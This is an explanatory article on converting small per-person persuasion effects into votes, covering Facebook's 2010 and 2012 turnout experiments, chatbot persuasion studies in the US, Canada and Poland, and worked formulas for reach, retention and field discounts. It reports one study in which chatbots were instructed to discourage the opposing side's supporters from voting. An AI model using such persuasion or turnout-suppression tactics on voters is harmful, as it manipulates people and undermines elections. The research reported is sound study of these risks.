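# Adding up small persuasion effects across electorates and mass user populations

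## The claim that small effects can decide elections

A campaign advert, a canvasser's visit or a conversation with a chatbot changes the average person's vote little or not at all. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate for advertising of less than one percentage point, or fewer than one voter in a hundred. Political scientists call such findings minimal effects, a name also used for the school of thought that campaigns and mass media change few votes. The usual reply is that elections are large and sometimes very close, so a shift too small to notice in any one person could add up, over millions of people, to more votes than the margin between the winner and the runner-up.

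Chatbots have strengthened that reply because a single operator can use them to hold conversations with a great many people at once. They run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce fluent text. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters who go through their ballots with ChatGPT, including a man in West Virginia who spent hours on his. About half of American adults report using chatbots, according to Pew Research Center figures that NPR cites. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that people use for everyday tasks, and no campaign runs it. But campaigns have started to run their own chatbots, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes several that text with voters on a candidate's behalf.

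An article from Bocconi, the Italian university, states the claim in its usual form: "A 5-point swing, applied across millions of voters, can decide elections." A five-point swing in votes would decide any close election and plenty that are not close, but the study the article describes measured attitudes toward policies. In that study, published in March 2025, Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg and four colleagues had 24 language models write messages of around 200 words on American policy issues such as immigration and healthcare. They showed the messages to nearly 26,000 Americans and compared people's attitudes just afterwards. One message moved opinion toward its position by 5.77 points on average. Turning that into a swing in votes means assuming that policy opinions convert into votes one for one, that the shift lasts until election day, that millions of voters read the message, and that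 nobody shows them the opposite message in the meantime.

### What a persuasion experiment measures

The per-person effect in such a claim should come from a randomized experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the message, or a control group, which gets nothing or something irrelevant. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, party and everything else, apart from chance differences. If their averages later differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference, which is the per-person effect.

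A per-person effect of one percentage point on votes is an average. Perhaps one person in a hundred switched to the candidate and the rest did not change, or perhaps three in a hundred switched toward the candidate and two switched away. The average alone cannot distinguish these cases, and it does not show that everyone became slightly more inclined to vote for the candidate.

Units cause the most confusion. Many experiments ask people to place themselves on an attitude scale, usually from 0 to 100, and report the effect in scale points. A percentage point, by contrast, means one voter in every hundred changing. Suppose 100 people rate two candidates on a scale from 0 (complete support for one) to 100 (complete support for the other), and each votes for the nearer candidate. If all 100 move from 20 to 24, the average rises by four scale points and no vote changes. If eight of them move from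 25 to 75 and the others stay put, the average also rises by four scale points, but eight votes change.

Real results fall somewhere in between, and researchers have to ask about votes separately to find out where. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports both measures for a chatbot experiment before the 2024 US presidential election. Supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and about one in 25 respondents changed their answer about how they would vote that day. Both figures are about four in 100, but they need not match in the next experiment. David Rand, a senior author on the research, also warned AFP that voting intentions are not actual votes.

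Besides persuading people to change whom they vote for, a campaign can mobilize people who would otherwise have stayed at home. A voter who switches from one leading candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it, whereas a mobilized voter changes it by one. A reminder to vote that brings out equal numbers on both sides does not change the margin.

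### Facebook's message to 61 million people

The best-known attempt to multiply a tiny effect by a very large audience was about voter mobilization and predates chatbots like ChatGPT by more than a decade. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, researchers from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego ran an experiment on every American adult who opened Facebook. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reported the result.

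About 60 million users saw a "social message" at the top of their News Feed. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a polling-place finder, and showed an "I Voted" button, a running count of the people who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 users saw the same message without the faces, and a control group of 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, so they could check whether those users had voted without relying on self-reports.

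Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the social message, which included faces, than in the control group. The message without faces had no measurable effect, with an estimate of 0.00. Adding faces raised clicks on the "I Voted" button by about two percentage points but raised actual voting by only 0.39, so using clicks to measure voting would have overstated the effect about fivefold.

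The 0.39-point estimate is also less precise than one might expect from a study with 61 million participants. Its standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate could be by chance, was 0.17 points, so the data are compatible with effects from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The main reason is the small control group. If the researchers matched its members to voting records at the same rate as everyone else, the comparison included only about 63,000 of them, and adding more users to the other group could not make up for that.

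Bond and colleagues put the direct effect at about 60,000 additional voters. According to the later paper on the 2012 repeat, the method is to multiply the per-person effect by the number of users with a matching voter record, then divide by 0.40, because the 13 states that supplied records hold about 40 per cent of the country's registered voters. For 2010 that comes to 0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40, or roughly 61,000. This counts the effect on everybody without a matchable record as zero, which is cautious and probably too low. Applying the same 0.39 per cent effect to all 60 million users gives 234,000, about four times as many, purely because more people count as reached. The statistical uncertainty is also large, with a range around 60,000 of about 9,000 to 114,000.

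Most of the votes in the paper's headline total came indirectly, through close friends who saw the message. The researchers compared the friends of people who saw the message with the friends of people who did not. For each close friend who had seen it, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other Facebook friends made no difference. With about ten close friends per user, this indirect effect added an estimated 280,000 votes, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. The indirect estimate deserves more caution than the direct one because it depends on the definition of a close friend. Bond and colleagues counted the top fifth of friendships by frequency of interaction as close and called that cutoff arbitrary.

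National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* quotes an outside researcher who was unimpressed by effects of a tenth or a hundredth of a percentage point. "That sounds like zero to me," he said, adding that recent news and political adverts have effects of about the same size. James Fowler, who co-wrote the study, granted that the effects were small but answered that a single message had produced them and that they sum to large totals. His answer holds for turnout, but higher turnout does not by itself change an election result. Bond and colleagues had that possibility in mind, and their paper cites Florida in 2000, where 537 votes settled the presidency, as a race that small changes in turnout could affect. A result depends on net votes moved, meaning the votes the favoured side gains minus the votes it loses. The Facebook message asked people to vote and favoured no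 party. If the 340,000 additional voters had split 52 to 48, the leading side would have gained 13,600 net votes, spread over the whole country. A platform that showed the reminder only to one party's supporters could have kept most of the gain on that party's side.

Facebook and its academic partners repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. This was a harder test because more people vote in presidential elections anyway, and campaigns already work to turn out the rest. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports the results for 15 million users matched to voting records. Turnout was 74.08 per cent among those who got the full treatment and 73.91 per cent among those who got none of it. Even with 15 million people, that 0.17-point difference could not be distinguished from chance. When the researchers adjusted for whether each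 person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) from 0.03 to 0.44. The adjustment is legitimate because past voting predicts present voting well, so accounting for it reduces noise. However, an effect that can be detected only with the adjustment is near the limit of what any study can detect.

The same multiplication gave 90,000 additional voters directly and 180,000 through close friends, this time counting only the top tenth of friendships. Converting the interval around the direct effect in the same way gives a range of about 11,000 to 160,000 votes. Jones and colleagues point out that the direct total was higher than in 2010, although the estimated effect per person was smaller. Facebook's audience had grown enough to more than offset the smaller effect.

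### Scale as the danger, and the doubts about reach

The worry about scale does not depend on AI being more persuasive than humans. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft philosophy paper, reads the early experiments as showing that language models persuade about as well as people do, and doubts that they will ever do much better, because humans are wary of anyone trying to change their minds. McKenna is still worried, because whoever has the money and technology to build a persuasive system can roll it out to huge numbers of people with little further effort, whereas a party that wants twice as many doorstep conversations needs roughly twice as many canvassers. A few powerful actors could then dominate the "marketplace of arguments", McKenna's term for the stock of arguments a society uses to discuss its affairs, and that would be a problem even if every argument they supplied were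 honest. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, regard AI's impact on elections as inevitable, since people increasingly look for information through language models instead of search engines. On this view, the Facebook experiments are a warning, because a single banner shown for one day moved more people to vote than any canvassing operation could easily match.

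Sceptics argue that persuasion has too little effect on each voter to add up to much. Simon and Altay (2025) point out in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that many voters acquire a party loyalty early in life, judge new information through it, and look for content that agrees with them. Voters also receive far more messages than they can take in. The 2024 US election cycle cost more than 15 billion dollars, yet good studies keep finding that political adverts have limited effects, and the disruption that many people predicted from AI that year did not happen. Simon and Altay suspect that the fear persists partly because people think others are more gullible than they are. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* stresses that a persuasive message has no effect on somebody who never engages with it. One Democratic firm told CBS News that the more than 3 million texts it had sent in the 2026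 campaign led to about 35,000 conversations, a little over one for every hundred texts.

The sceptical evidence is strongest for campaigns that send messages to people who did not ask for them. It applies less to the man in West Virginia, who opened ChatGPT himself and stayed for hours. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. This fits McKenna's view that a big audience matters more than a clever argument, but also Simon and Altay's view that a clever argument with an ordinary audience achieves little.

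The remaining disagreement is about the sizes of specific quantities. The Facebook researchers could ignore several of these because their message was nonpartisan and reached people in ordinary life on election day.

| Quantity | What it means | The Facebook message of 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-person effect | The average change that one exposure or conversation causes, measured against a control group | 0.39 percentage points of turnout |
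| Retention | The share of the immediate effect that is still there at a later date, such as election day | No time to fade: users saw it on election day |
| Field discount | The ratio of an effect in ordinary life to the effect in a survey experiment that paid for people's attention | Not needed: the experiment took place in ordinary life |
| Reach | The share of voters, or of users, who actually receive the message or have the conversation | 60 million users, about a quarter of the voting-age population |
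| Selective uptake | The tendency of people who already agree with a message to be the ones who choose to receive it | None: users did not choose whether to get the banner |
| Cancellation | The part of one side's persuasive effect that opposing persuasion undoes | No opposing side: the message backed no candidate |
| Margin | The winner's lead over the runner-up | Not tested: the researchers counted additional voters, whichever way they voted |

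For a chatbot that argues for a candidate, all of these are open questions. Several of them are also multiplied together, so overestimating three of those by 50% each gives more than three times the true number of votes.

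## Calculating votes moved from a per-person effect

For a message that aims to change people's choice of candidate, these quantities combine in one multiplication:

net votes moved = voters × reach × immediate effect on vote choice × retention × field discount × (1 − share cancelled)

The first two terms give the number of people who have the conversation. Multiplying by the immediate effect gives the votes that would move if everyone voted as soon as the conversation ended. Retention and the field discount reduce that number, and the last term removes the votes that opposing messages win back. If opposing messages undo 40 per cent of the effect, the share cancelled is 0.4 and 60 per cent of the votes remain.

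The definitions of the terms have to fit together. If reach counts everyone who saw an advert for a chatbot, the effect must also be measured per advert seen, which is far smaller than the effect per conversation. The participants in the experiment also have to resemble the people the campaign reaches.

### A state with 5 million voters

Imagine a state where 5 million people vote and one campaign runs a chatbot that argues for its candidate. One per cent of the voters, or 50,000 people, each have one conversation with it. An experiment has found that a conversation raises the candidate's vote by four percentage points, so 2,000 votes move at first. One third of the effect lasts until election day, which leaves about 667 votes. No opposing campaign responds, so none of the effect is cancelled. If all 667 votes come from the other leading candidate, the margin changes by about 1,333.

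That calculation assumes the experiment's full effect would carry over to a real campaign. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey experiment's effect would remain in a real campaign. Their median answer was 14 per cent, which would reduce the 667 votes to about 93.

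| Step | The chatbot reaches 1 per cent | The chatbot reaches 20 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who have the conversation | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Votes moved at first (4 points) | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Votes left on election day (one third) | 667 | 13,333 |
| Change in the margin if voters switch | 1,333 | 26,667 |
| Votes left after a field discount of 14 per cent | 93 | 1,867 |
| Change in the margin after the discount | 187 | 3,733 |

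Because the terms multiply, overstating any one of them by 10 per cent overstates the answer by 10 per cent. But some terms vary much more than others. Raising reach from 1 to 20 per cent multiplies the votes moved by 20. To get the same gain from a more persuasive chatbot, the campaign would need one that moved 80 voters in every hundred instead of four. Perfect retention would only triple the total. The answer therefore depends most on reach, in line with the argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*.

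The field discount affects the result almost as much as reach does. The 12 experts' answers ran from 1 per cent to 60 per cent, which at 1 per cent reach means anything from 7 votes to 400. A campaign can buy more reach but not a better field discount, and the range is wide mostly because so little is known about the discount.

### Switching and mobilizing

Suppose a candidate trails by 1,000 votes. If 501 of her opponent's voters switch to her, she wins by two, because each switch changes the margin by two. If she relies on people who would otherwise have stayed at home, each of whom changes the margin by one, she needs 1,001. Discouraging an opponent's supporter from voting or winning over a minor candidate's supporter also changes the margin by one.

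The same formula works for mobilization, except that the immediate effect is the change in turnout, and only the difference between the two sides' additional voters counts. If the invented state's chatbot talked to 50,000 of the candidate's own supporters and raised their turnout by four percentage points, the same one-third retention would leave 667 additional votes, and the margin would change by 667 instead of 1,333.

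*Not by turnout alone*, a study of the 2012 and 2016 US presidential elections, points out that results can change between elections only if different people vote or regular voters choose differently. Donald Trump's gains among Latino voters show how much more a switched vote can count than a new one. *A change of minds*, an essay from the Latino polling group Equis, reports that people who switched between the parties were only 6 per cent of the Latino electorate in 2024, while new voters were about four times as numerous. Yet switching accounted for roughly 70 per cent of Trump's 8.4-point gain in his share of the two-party vote. The new voters split 51 to 49 in his favour, so every thousand of them gave him a lead of only 20 votes. These figures rely on what people told pollsters after the election, and people do not always report their past votes accurately.

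The two-to-one rule applies to a margin counted in votes, but campaigns often work with vote shares. If a candidate has a share *p* of *N* votes, one switcher raises that share by 1/*N*. One new supporter raises it by only (1 − *p*)/(*N* + 1), because the total number of votes also grows. In a large electorate, a switcher is worth about 1/(1 − *p*) new supporters. That is two for a candidate at 50 per cent and 2.5 for one at 60 per cent. For Trump, who started from 37 per cent among Latinos according to Equis, it was about 1.6. The ratio for the election result is still exactly two, because the candidate with more votes wins.

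### What an average effect can hide

The first 2,000 votes in the invented state could have moved in very different ways. Perhaps 2,000 of the 50,000 people changed their minds completely and the other 48,000 did not change at all. Or perhaps all 50,000 became four percentage points more likely to choose the candidate, so that each added 0.04 of a vote on average, and 50,000 × 0.04 is again 2,000. The totals agree because the average effect is the total change divided by the number of people, so multiplying it by the number of people gives the total again.

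The difference matters when a campaign applies the average to other people. Suppose the whole four-point effect came from one tenth of the participants, people with no firm party loyalty, who moved by 40 points. A chatbot used only by committed partisans would move nobody, while one used only by people without firm loyalty would have ten times the average effect. The difference also matters for repeated conversations, because a second conversation would have no further effect if the first had already persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

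### Common mistakes

A calculation can follow the formula exactly and still be wrong because one of the numbers measures something else. The most common mistake is treating scale points as votes. For example, Bailey and Torres report that the pro-Harris chatbot of 2024 moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 scale points. Taking 3.9 per cent of an electorate as the number of votes moved would make this mistake.

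In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, similar shifts in average opinion came with very different changes in support. Participants talked to a chatbot about one of three policies and then rated the policy on a five-point scale. The average rating moved toward the chatbot's position by 0.43 of a point on the minimum wage and 0.48 on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, but the share of people who supported that position rose by 12.5 percentage points on the minimum wage and 20.3 on tuition. On a 0–100 scale, the average shifts are about 11 and 12 points. Reading them as percentage points of support would slightly underestimate the change on the minimum wage and greatly underestimate it on tuition.

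With candidates, the error can easily be an overestimate instead. If a four-point shift on a preference scale changes only one vote in a hundred, the estimate for the invented state falls from 667 votes to 167. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlate with its effects on behaviour, so a bigger shift in attitudes may not mean a bigger shift in votes. Chen and colleagues mistakenly call their totals votes, though they measured support for policies.

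The 3.9-point effect also applies only to likely Trump voters. People who already plan to vote for Harris cannot switch to her, so a chatbot can only keep a few of them from defecting or staying at home. If the invented state splits evenly and the chatbot moves four in every hundred of the candidate's opponents but none of her supporters, the average effect across everyone who talks to it is two points, and the 667 votes become 333. The safest method is to calculate each group separately and add the results, because the gap between groups is hard to guess. On tuition, the chatbot in Chen and colleagues' study raised support by 16.9 points among people who had opposed the policy and by 20.3 points among all participants, so the others must have moved more than the opponents. Many of them may have been undecided, and an election between two well-known candidates has fewer undecided people.

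The largest errors come from assuming that the message reaches everyone. In the invented state, that assumption turns 667 votes into 66,667. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint on AI and political information, predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even if AI use becomes widespread. Making a chatbot available also doesn't mean that people will use it. Chen and colleagues paid for adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot about a policy. The adverts reached 8,253 users, of whom 73, fewer than one in a hundred, typed at least two statements to the chatbot. Scaled up to 130 million American adults, that rate gives about 1.1 million conversations, and a five-point effect gives their estimate of 57,000 votes. Applying the five points to all 130 million would have given 6.5 million votes.

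A campaign that counts its converts is likely to report a gross figure. Suppose 3,500 of the 50,000 people in the invented state switch to the candidate after the conversation and 1,500 switch away. The net change is 2,000, which gives a final figure of 667 votes. Counting only the 3,500 gives 1,167. Even the net count needs a control group, because some people change their minds during any campaign whether or not they talk to a chatbot. Latino voters also switched in both directions in 2024. About 11 per cent of Latinos who had voted for Biden in 2020 told Equis they had switched to Trump, while a smaller number moved the other way.

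The opposite error is to discount for the same thing twice. Chen and colleagues asked their experts about attitudes one day after people saw an unskippable YouTube advert. The 14 per cent therefore already includes the effects of people looking away during the advert and of a day's fading. Multiplying it by a retention figure that starts from the end of the conversation, as in the example of the invented state, counts the first day's fading twice. If a fifth of the effect disappears in a day, the field discount without the fading is 17.5 per cent, and the 93 votes become 117.

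Inattention is probably the bigger problem. Someone who types replies to a chatbot is paying at least some attention, so a discount designed for adverts that people ignore is too large for a count of actual conversations, and 93 votes looks too low. But 667 is probably too high, because it is calculated as if volunteers in ordinary life respond just as paid survey participants do.

Chen and colleagues' totals depend heavily on this choice. For adverts, they took the five-point effect that remained five weeks after people watched a persuasive video and multiplied it by 1 per cent, the lowest answer any expert gave. Across the 42 million people a month-long YouTube campaign could reach, the resulting 0.05-point effect comes to 21,000 votes. The median answer of 14 per cent would have given 294,000. For chatbots, they applied no field discount. They acknowledge both choices, but the totals of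 21,000 votes for adverts and 57,000 for chatbots are not directly comparable.

Finally, three conversations have less than three times the effect of one. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) had undecided American voters search for information about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on an imitation of Google. Among voters whose results were ordered to favour one candidate, the number who would vote for that candidate had risen by 14.3 per cent after one search, 20.2 per cent after two and 22.6 per cent after three, roughly half what tripling the first figure would give. If conversations in the invented state followed the same pattern, three each would raise the four-point effect to about 6.3 points instead of 12, and the votes left on election day from 667 to about 1,050 instead of 2,000. Entering 150,000 conversations as 150,000 people in the reach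 term makes the same mistake, because it gives repeat conversations the full effect of a first one.

Nobody knows whether chatbots follow that pattern. Epstein, Newland and Tang did not preregister their methods, and their participants did all three searches in one sitting. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) review earlier research on partisan news in which a second exposure added less than the first, or nothing. They also tried to measure the build-up with articles about legalizing marijuana, in a survey that began with 7,393 people, but concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistically large number of participants. Until better data are available, an estimate should count each person once and treat any gain from repetition as a separate assumption.

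### A published calculation

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this kind of multiplication for a whole country in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. They studied tools that reply to a question with a single answer, such as Amazon's Alexa or the box that Google sometimes puts above its search results. They asked Americans to choose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia, so that most participants would start without a preference. In one experiment, biased answer boxes raised the number of people who chose the favoured candidate by about 39 per cent.

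That is a relative increase, and the paper converts it correctly. If undecided voters start out evenly split, 39 per cent of 50 is 19.5, so 19.5 of every hundred change sides. The calculation then supposes that 150 million Americans vote and that 10 per cent of them are undecided and rely on such answers:

150,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.39 × 0.5 ≈ 2.9 million votes

Since these voters switch, the margin changes by 5.8 million. The paper avoids two of the mistakes above, because it applies an effect measured among undecided people only to undecided people and does not assume that everyone is reachable. But it has no terms for retention, the field discount or cancellation, so it in effect assumes that the whole effect lasts, that it is as large at home as in the experiment, and that nothing opposes it. Multiplying the 2.9 million votes by the invented state's values of one third and 14 per cent reduces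 them to about 137,000. Those two values may be wrong for answer boxes, but leaving them out is the same as setting both to 100 per cent, the most generous values possible.

Epstein and colleagues argue that the true figure is probably higher than theirs. They say a rival campaign can answer a television advert but cannot correct a technology company's algorithm. This is partly right, but a rival does not need to correct the algorithm if it can reach the same voters by other means. They also say voters would meet the same bias repeatedly over weeks or months. In the paper's own experiment with an imitation of Alexa, however, the increase was 43.8 per cent after one question and 65.8 per cent after six, so six answers had about one and a half times the effect of one. Finally, they say as many as 60 per cent of voters may be undecided six months before an election. But those voters have six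 months to hear from everyone else. By election day they know far more about the candidates than the participants knew about two Australian politicians, so a single biased answer competes with much more information.

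## How far one conversation moves a vote, and for how long

The calculation for the invented state assumed that one conversation raises a candidate's vote by four percentage points, and that a third of this effect lasts until election day. The main experiment, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025), found about half that initial effect for a US presidential election. Four points may be too low for less familiar contests.

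### Conversations about candidates

According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens in late August and early September 2024. Each talked for about eight minutes with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Before and after the conversation, they placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) and answered a separate question about whom they would vote for if the election were that day.

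After the conversations, the two groups' averages were 2.9 scale points apart. Bailey and Torres report 3.9 points, but that figure is for likely Trump voters alone. David Rand told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

The team repeated the experiment in 2025 with 1,530 people before the Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the Polish presidential election. With the standard instructions, the two groups ended 10.0 scale points apart in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, because nobody had a neutral conversation. A campaign runs only one chatbot and needs to know its effect compared with no conversation, which is about half the gap if both chatbots work equally well. In Poland, the chatbot that argued for Karol Nawrocki moved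 people 5.2 points toward him.

### From "one in 25" to one in 47

Wilkins writes in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds* that chatbots can persuade roughly one person in 25 to change their vote, and AFP gave the same figure. The supplement to the Nature paper reports smaller effects. The share of participants who would vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.41 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump chatbot. That is one additional Harris voter for every 47 conversations and one additional Trump voter for every 71.

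Both figures are shares of everyone who talked to that chatbot, including people who already supported its candidate. Harris gained about as much among Trump supporters as among her own, so counting only Trump supporters does not raise the pro-Harris figure to one in 25. The press figure may count everyone who changed their answer in any way, or it may come from misreading the 3.9 scale points as a percentage of people.

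Harris could gain votes among her own supporters because some were unsure whether they would vote. The pro-Harris chatbot raised her supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 points on a 0–100 scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his supporters' by 2.6. The chatbots also had instructions to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but these instructions had no measurable effect.

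These before-and-after changes can include people who made up their minds simply because a survey asked them the same question twice, and without a neutral group there is no way to subtract them. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Harris's share was 3.06 points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, and Trump's share was 2.22 points lower. Her margin over Trump was therefore about 5.3 points higher in the first group. Half of that, about 2.6 points, is a fair estimate of one chatbot's effect on the margin.

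In the invented state, 50,000 such conversations would change the margin by about 1,300 votes on the day they took place. The earlier assumption that 2,000 people would switch sides gave a change of 4,000 votes. Roughly a tenth of the American participants named neither candidate, so not all the gains were switches, which explains part of the difference.

### Familiar candidates and unfamiliar questions

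The chatbots moved votes much further in Canada. The share of people who would vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with the pro-Carney chatbot, and the share for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the pro-Poilievre one. The Canadian sample was smaller, and the data are compatible with an effect of 4.5 to 9.9 points for Poilievre, but even the bottom of that range is twice the American figure.

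The largest shifts came on a question that few people had thought about. A week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had 501 people in Massachusetts talk to a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 who did not start with an extreme view, those who heard the case for "yes" and those who heard the case for "no" ended up 22.7 scale points apart. Even strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more favourable than a control group.

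Rand suggests in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the peer review file for the Nature paper, that a few more facts made little difference to Americans because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Consistent with this, Poilievre's gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5 when the researchers told the Canadian chatbot not to use facts and evidence. In Poland, by contrast, the chatbot persuaded about as well without tailoring its arguments to the individual, or without advice on how to persuade. If facts account for most of the persuasion, a conversation should have the most effect where voters know the least, such as in a primary, a local race or a referendum on an obscure subject. An effect measured in one of those contests would be much too high an estimate for a presidential election.

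### Chatbots against adverts, canvassers and debaters

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure views on policies rather than candidates. The largest of these, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, Science, December 2025), covered 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Of the eight strategies it compared, telling the model to pack the conversation with information worked best, shifting views 2.26 points more than simply telling it to persuade.

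Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found no overall benefit. It made some models slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 considerably less so. They mainly compared chatbots with real campaign videos, using a sample of 12,988 Americans in August 2025. They counted the people who supported a policy, so their results are in percentage points. A conversation raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The chatbots raised opposition to a 15-dollar minimum wage by 13.6 points, and the video raised it by 5.9.

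The minimum-wage comparison is the weaker of the two. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate of 9.7 points from their earlier study and reweighted it to fit the new participants, which reduced it to 5.9. Both comparisons are also per person and don't account for time. The typical participant in a conversation received 614 words from the chatbot and typed 68, which takes several times as long as watching a short video. A campaign can show an advert to many people who would never agree to a conversation with a chatbot, and an advantage of 1.5 to 2.3 times per person disappears if the advert reaches three times as many people.

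A human canvasser needs the voter's time as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people in the UK hold text conversations with an AI model or a human. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions before and after talking for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The human persuaders included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In most of the human groups, the best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

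| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in scale points, compared with a neutral chat |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The paper labels these figures percentage points, but they are points on a 0–100 attitude scale. It also reports that 48 per cent of participants who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

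The AI models owed their lead to how fast they wrote. They produced 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down and limited them to replies of about 50 words, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and persuaded no better than the coached debaters. A campaign chatbot that sends short text messages probably resembles these restricted models more closely, so an estimate of its effect should start from their figure, which is about 4 points below that of the unrestricted models.

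### Turning an attitude shift into votes

When an experiment measures only attitudes, somebody has to convert scale points into votes. Suppose every voter moves by the same small amount on a scale where 50 is the point of indifference. The votes that change belong to people who started just short of 50, so:

share of votes changed ≈ size of the shift × share of voters per scale point near 50

If voters are spread evenly over the scale, with one per cent at each point, a four-point shift changes four per cent of votes. If most voters cluster at the ends and only 0.2 per cent are at each point near the middle, the same shift changes 0.8 per cent.

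In reality, people do not all move by the same amount. The Nature experiments allow a check because they asked about both preference and votes. The table shows the gap between the two chatbots' groups on each measure. For votes, this is the average of the gaps in the two candidates' shares.

| Contest | Gap in preference (scale points) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) | Votes per scale point |
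| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US presidential election | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Canadian federal election | 10.0 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Polish first round | 9.9 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Polish runoff | 9.9 | 12.3 | 1.2 |

One scale point corresponded to roughly one percentage point of votes in all four cases. That is closer to one for one than the formula would give for a polarized country like the United States, probably because a few people moved a long way while most hardly moved. One for one is therefore a sensible starting guess for somebody who has only a preference scale between two candidates.

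It is only a guess, though, because the ratio of votes to scale points varies. The two Polish rows use the same conversations and the same preference scale, but the second has more than one and a half times as many votes per point. Other candidates stood in the first round, so a participant could come to prefer Nawrocki to his main rival and still vote for someone else. The ratio also varies between groups. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 scale points toward Harris, but only about 2% of them switched to her. On policy questions the ratio can be well above one, as it was in the earlier experiment on tuition.

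Two of the Nature paper's referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, asked in the peer review file what an answer of 50 on the scale means, since it could come from somebody who likes both candidates, dislikes both or does not care, and these people would behave differently on election day. Another referee doubted that one could infer anything about the result of a national election, where many other messages compete for attention, from a shift of two or three points. Rand answered with the figures on stated vote choice, which address the conversion from scale points to votes. But participants stated their choice minutes after the conversation, so the figures don't show what happens once other messages arrive.

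### Saying and doing

Even a stated vote is only a survey answer. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* is the most direct test of how much that matters, and it found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. In the study, 14,779 UK adults talked to AI models about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

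Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which are large effects on actual behavior. But the instruction to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of eight for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

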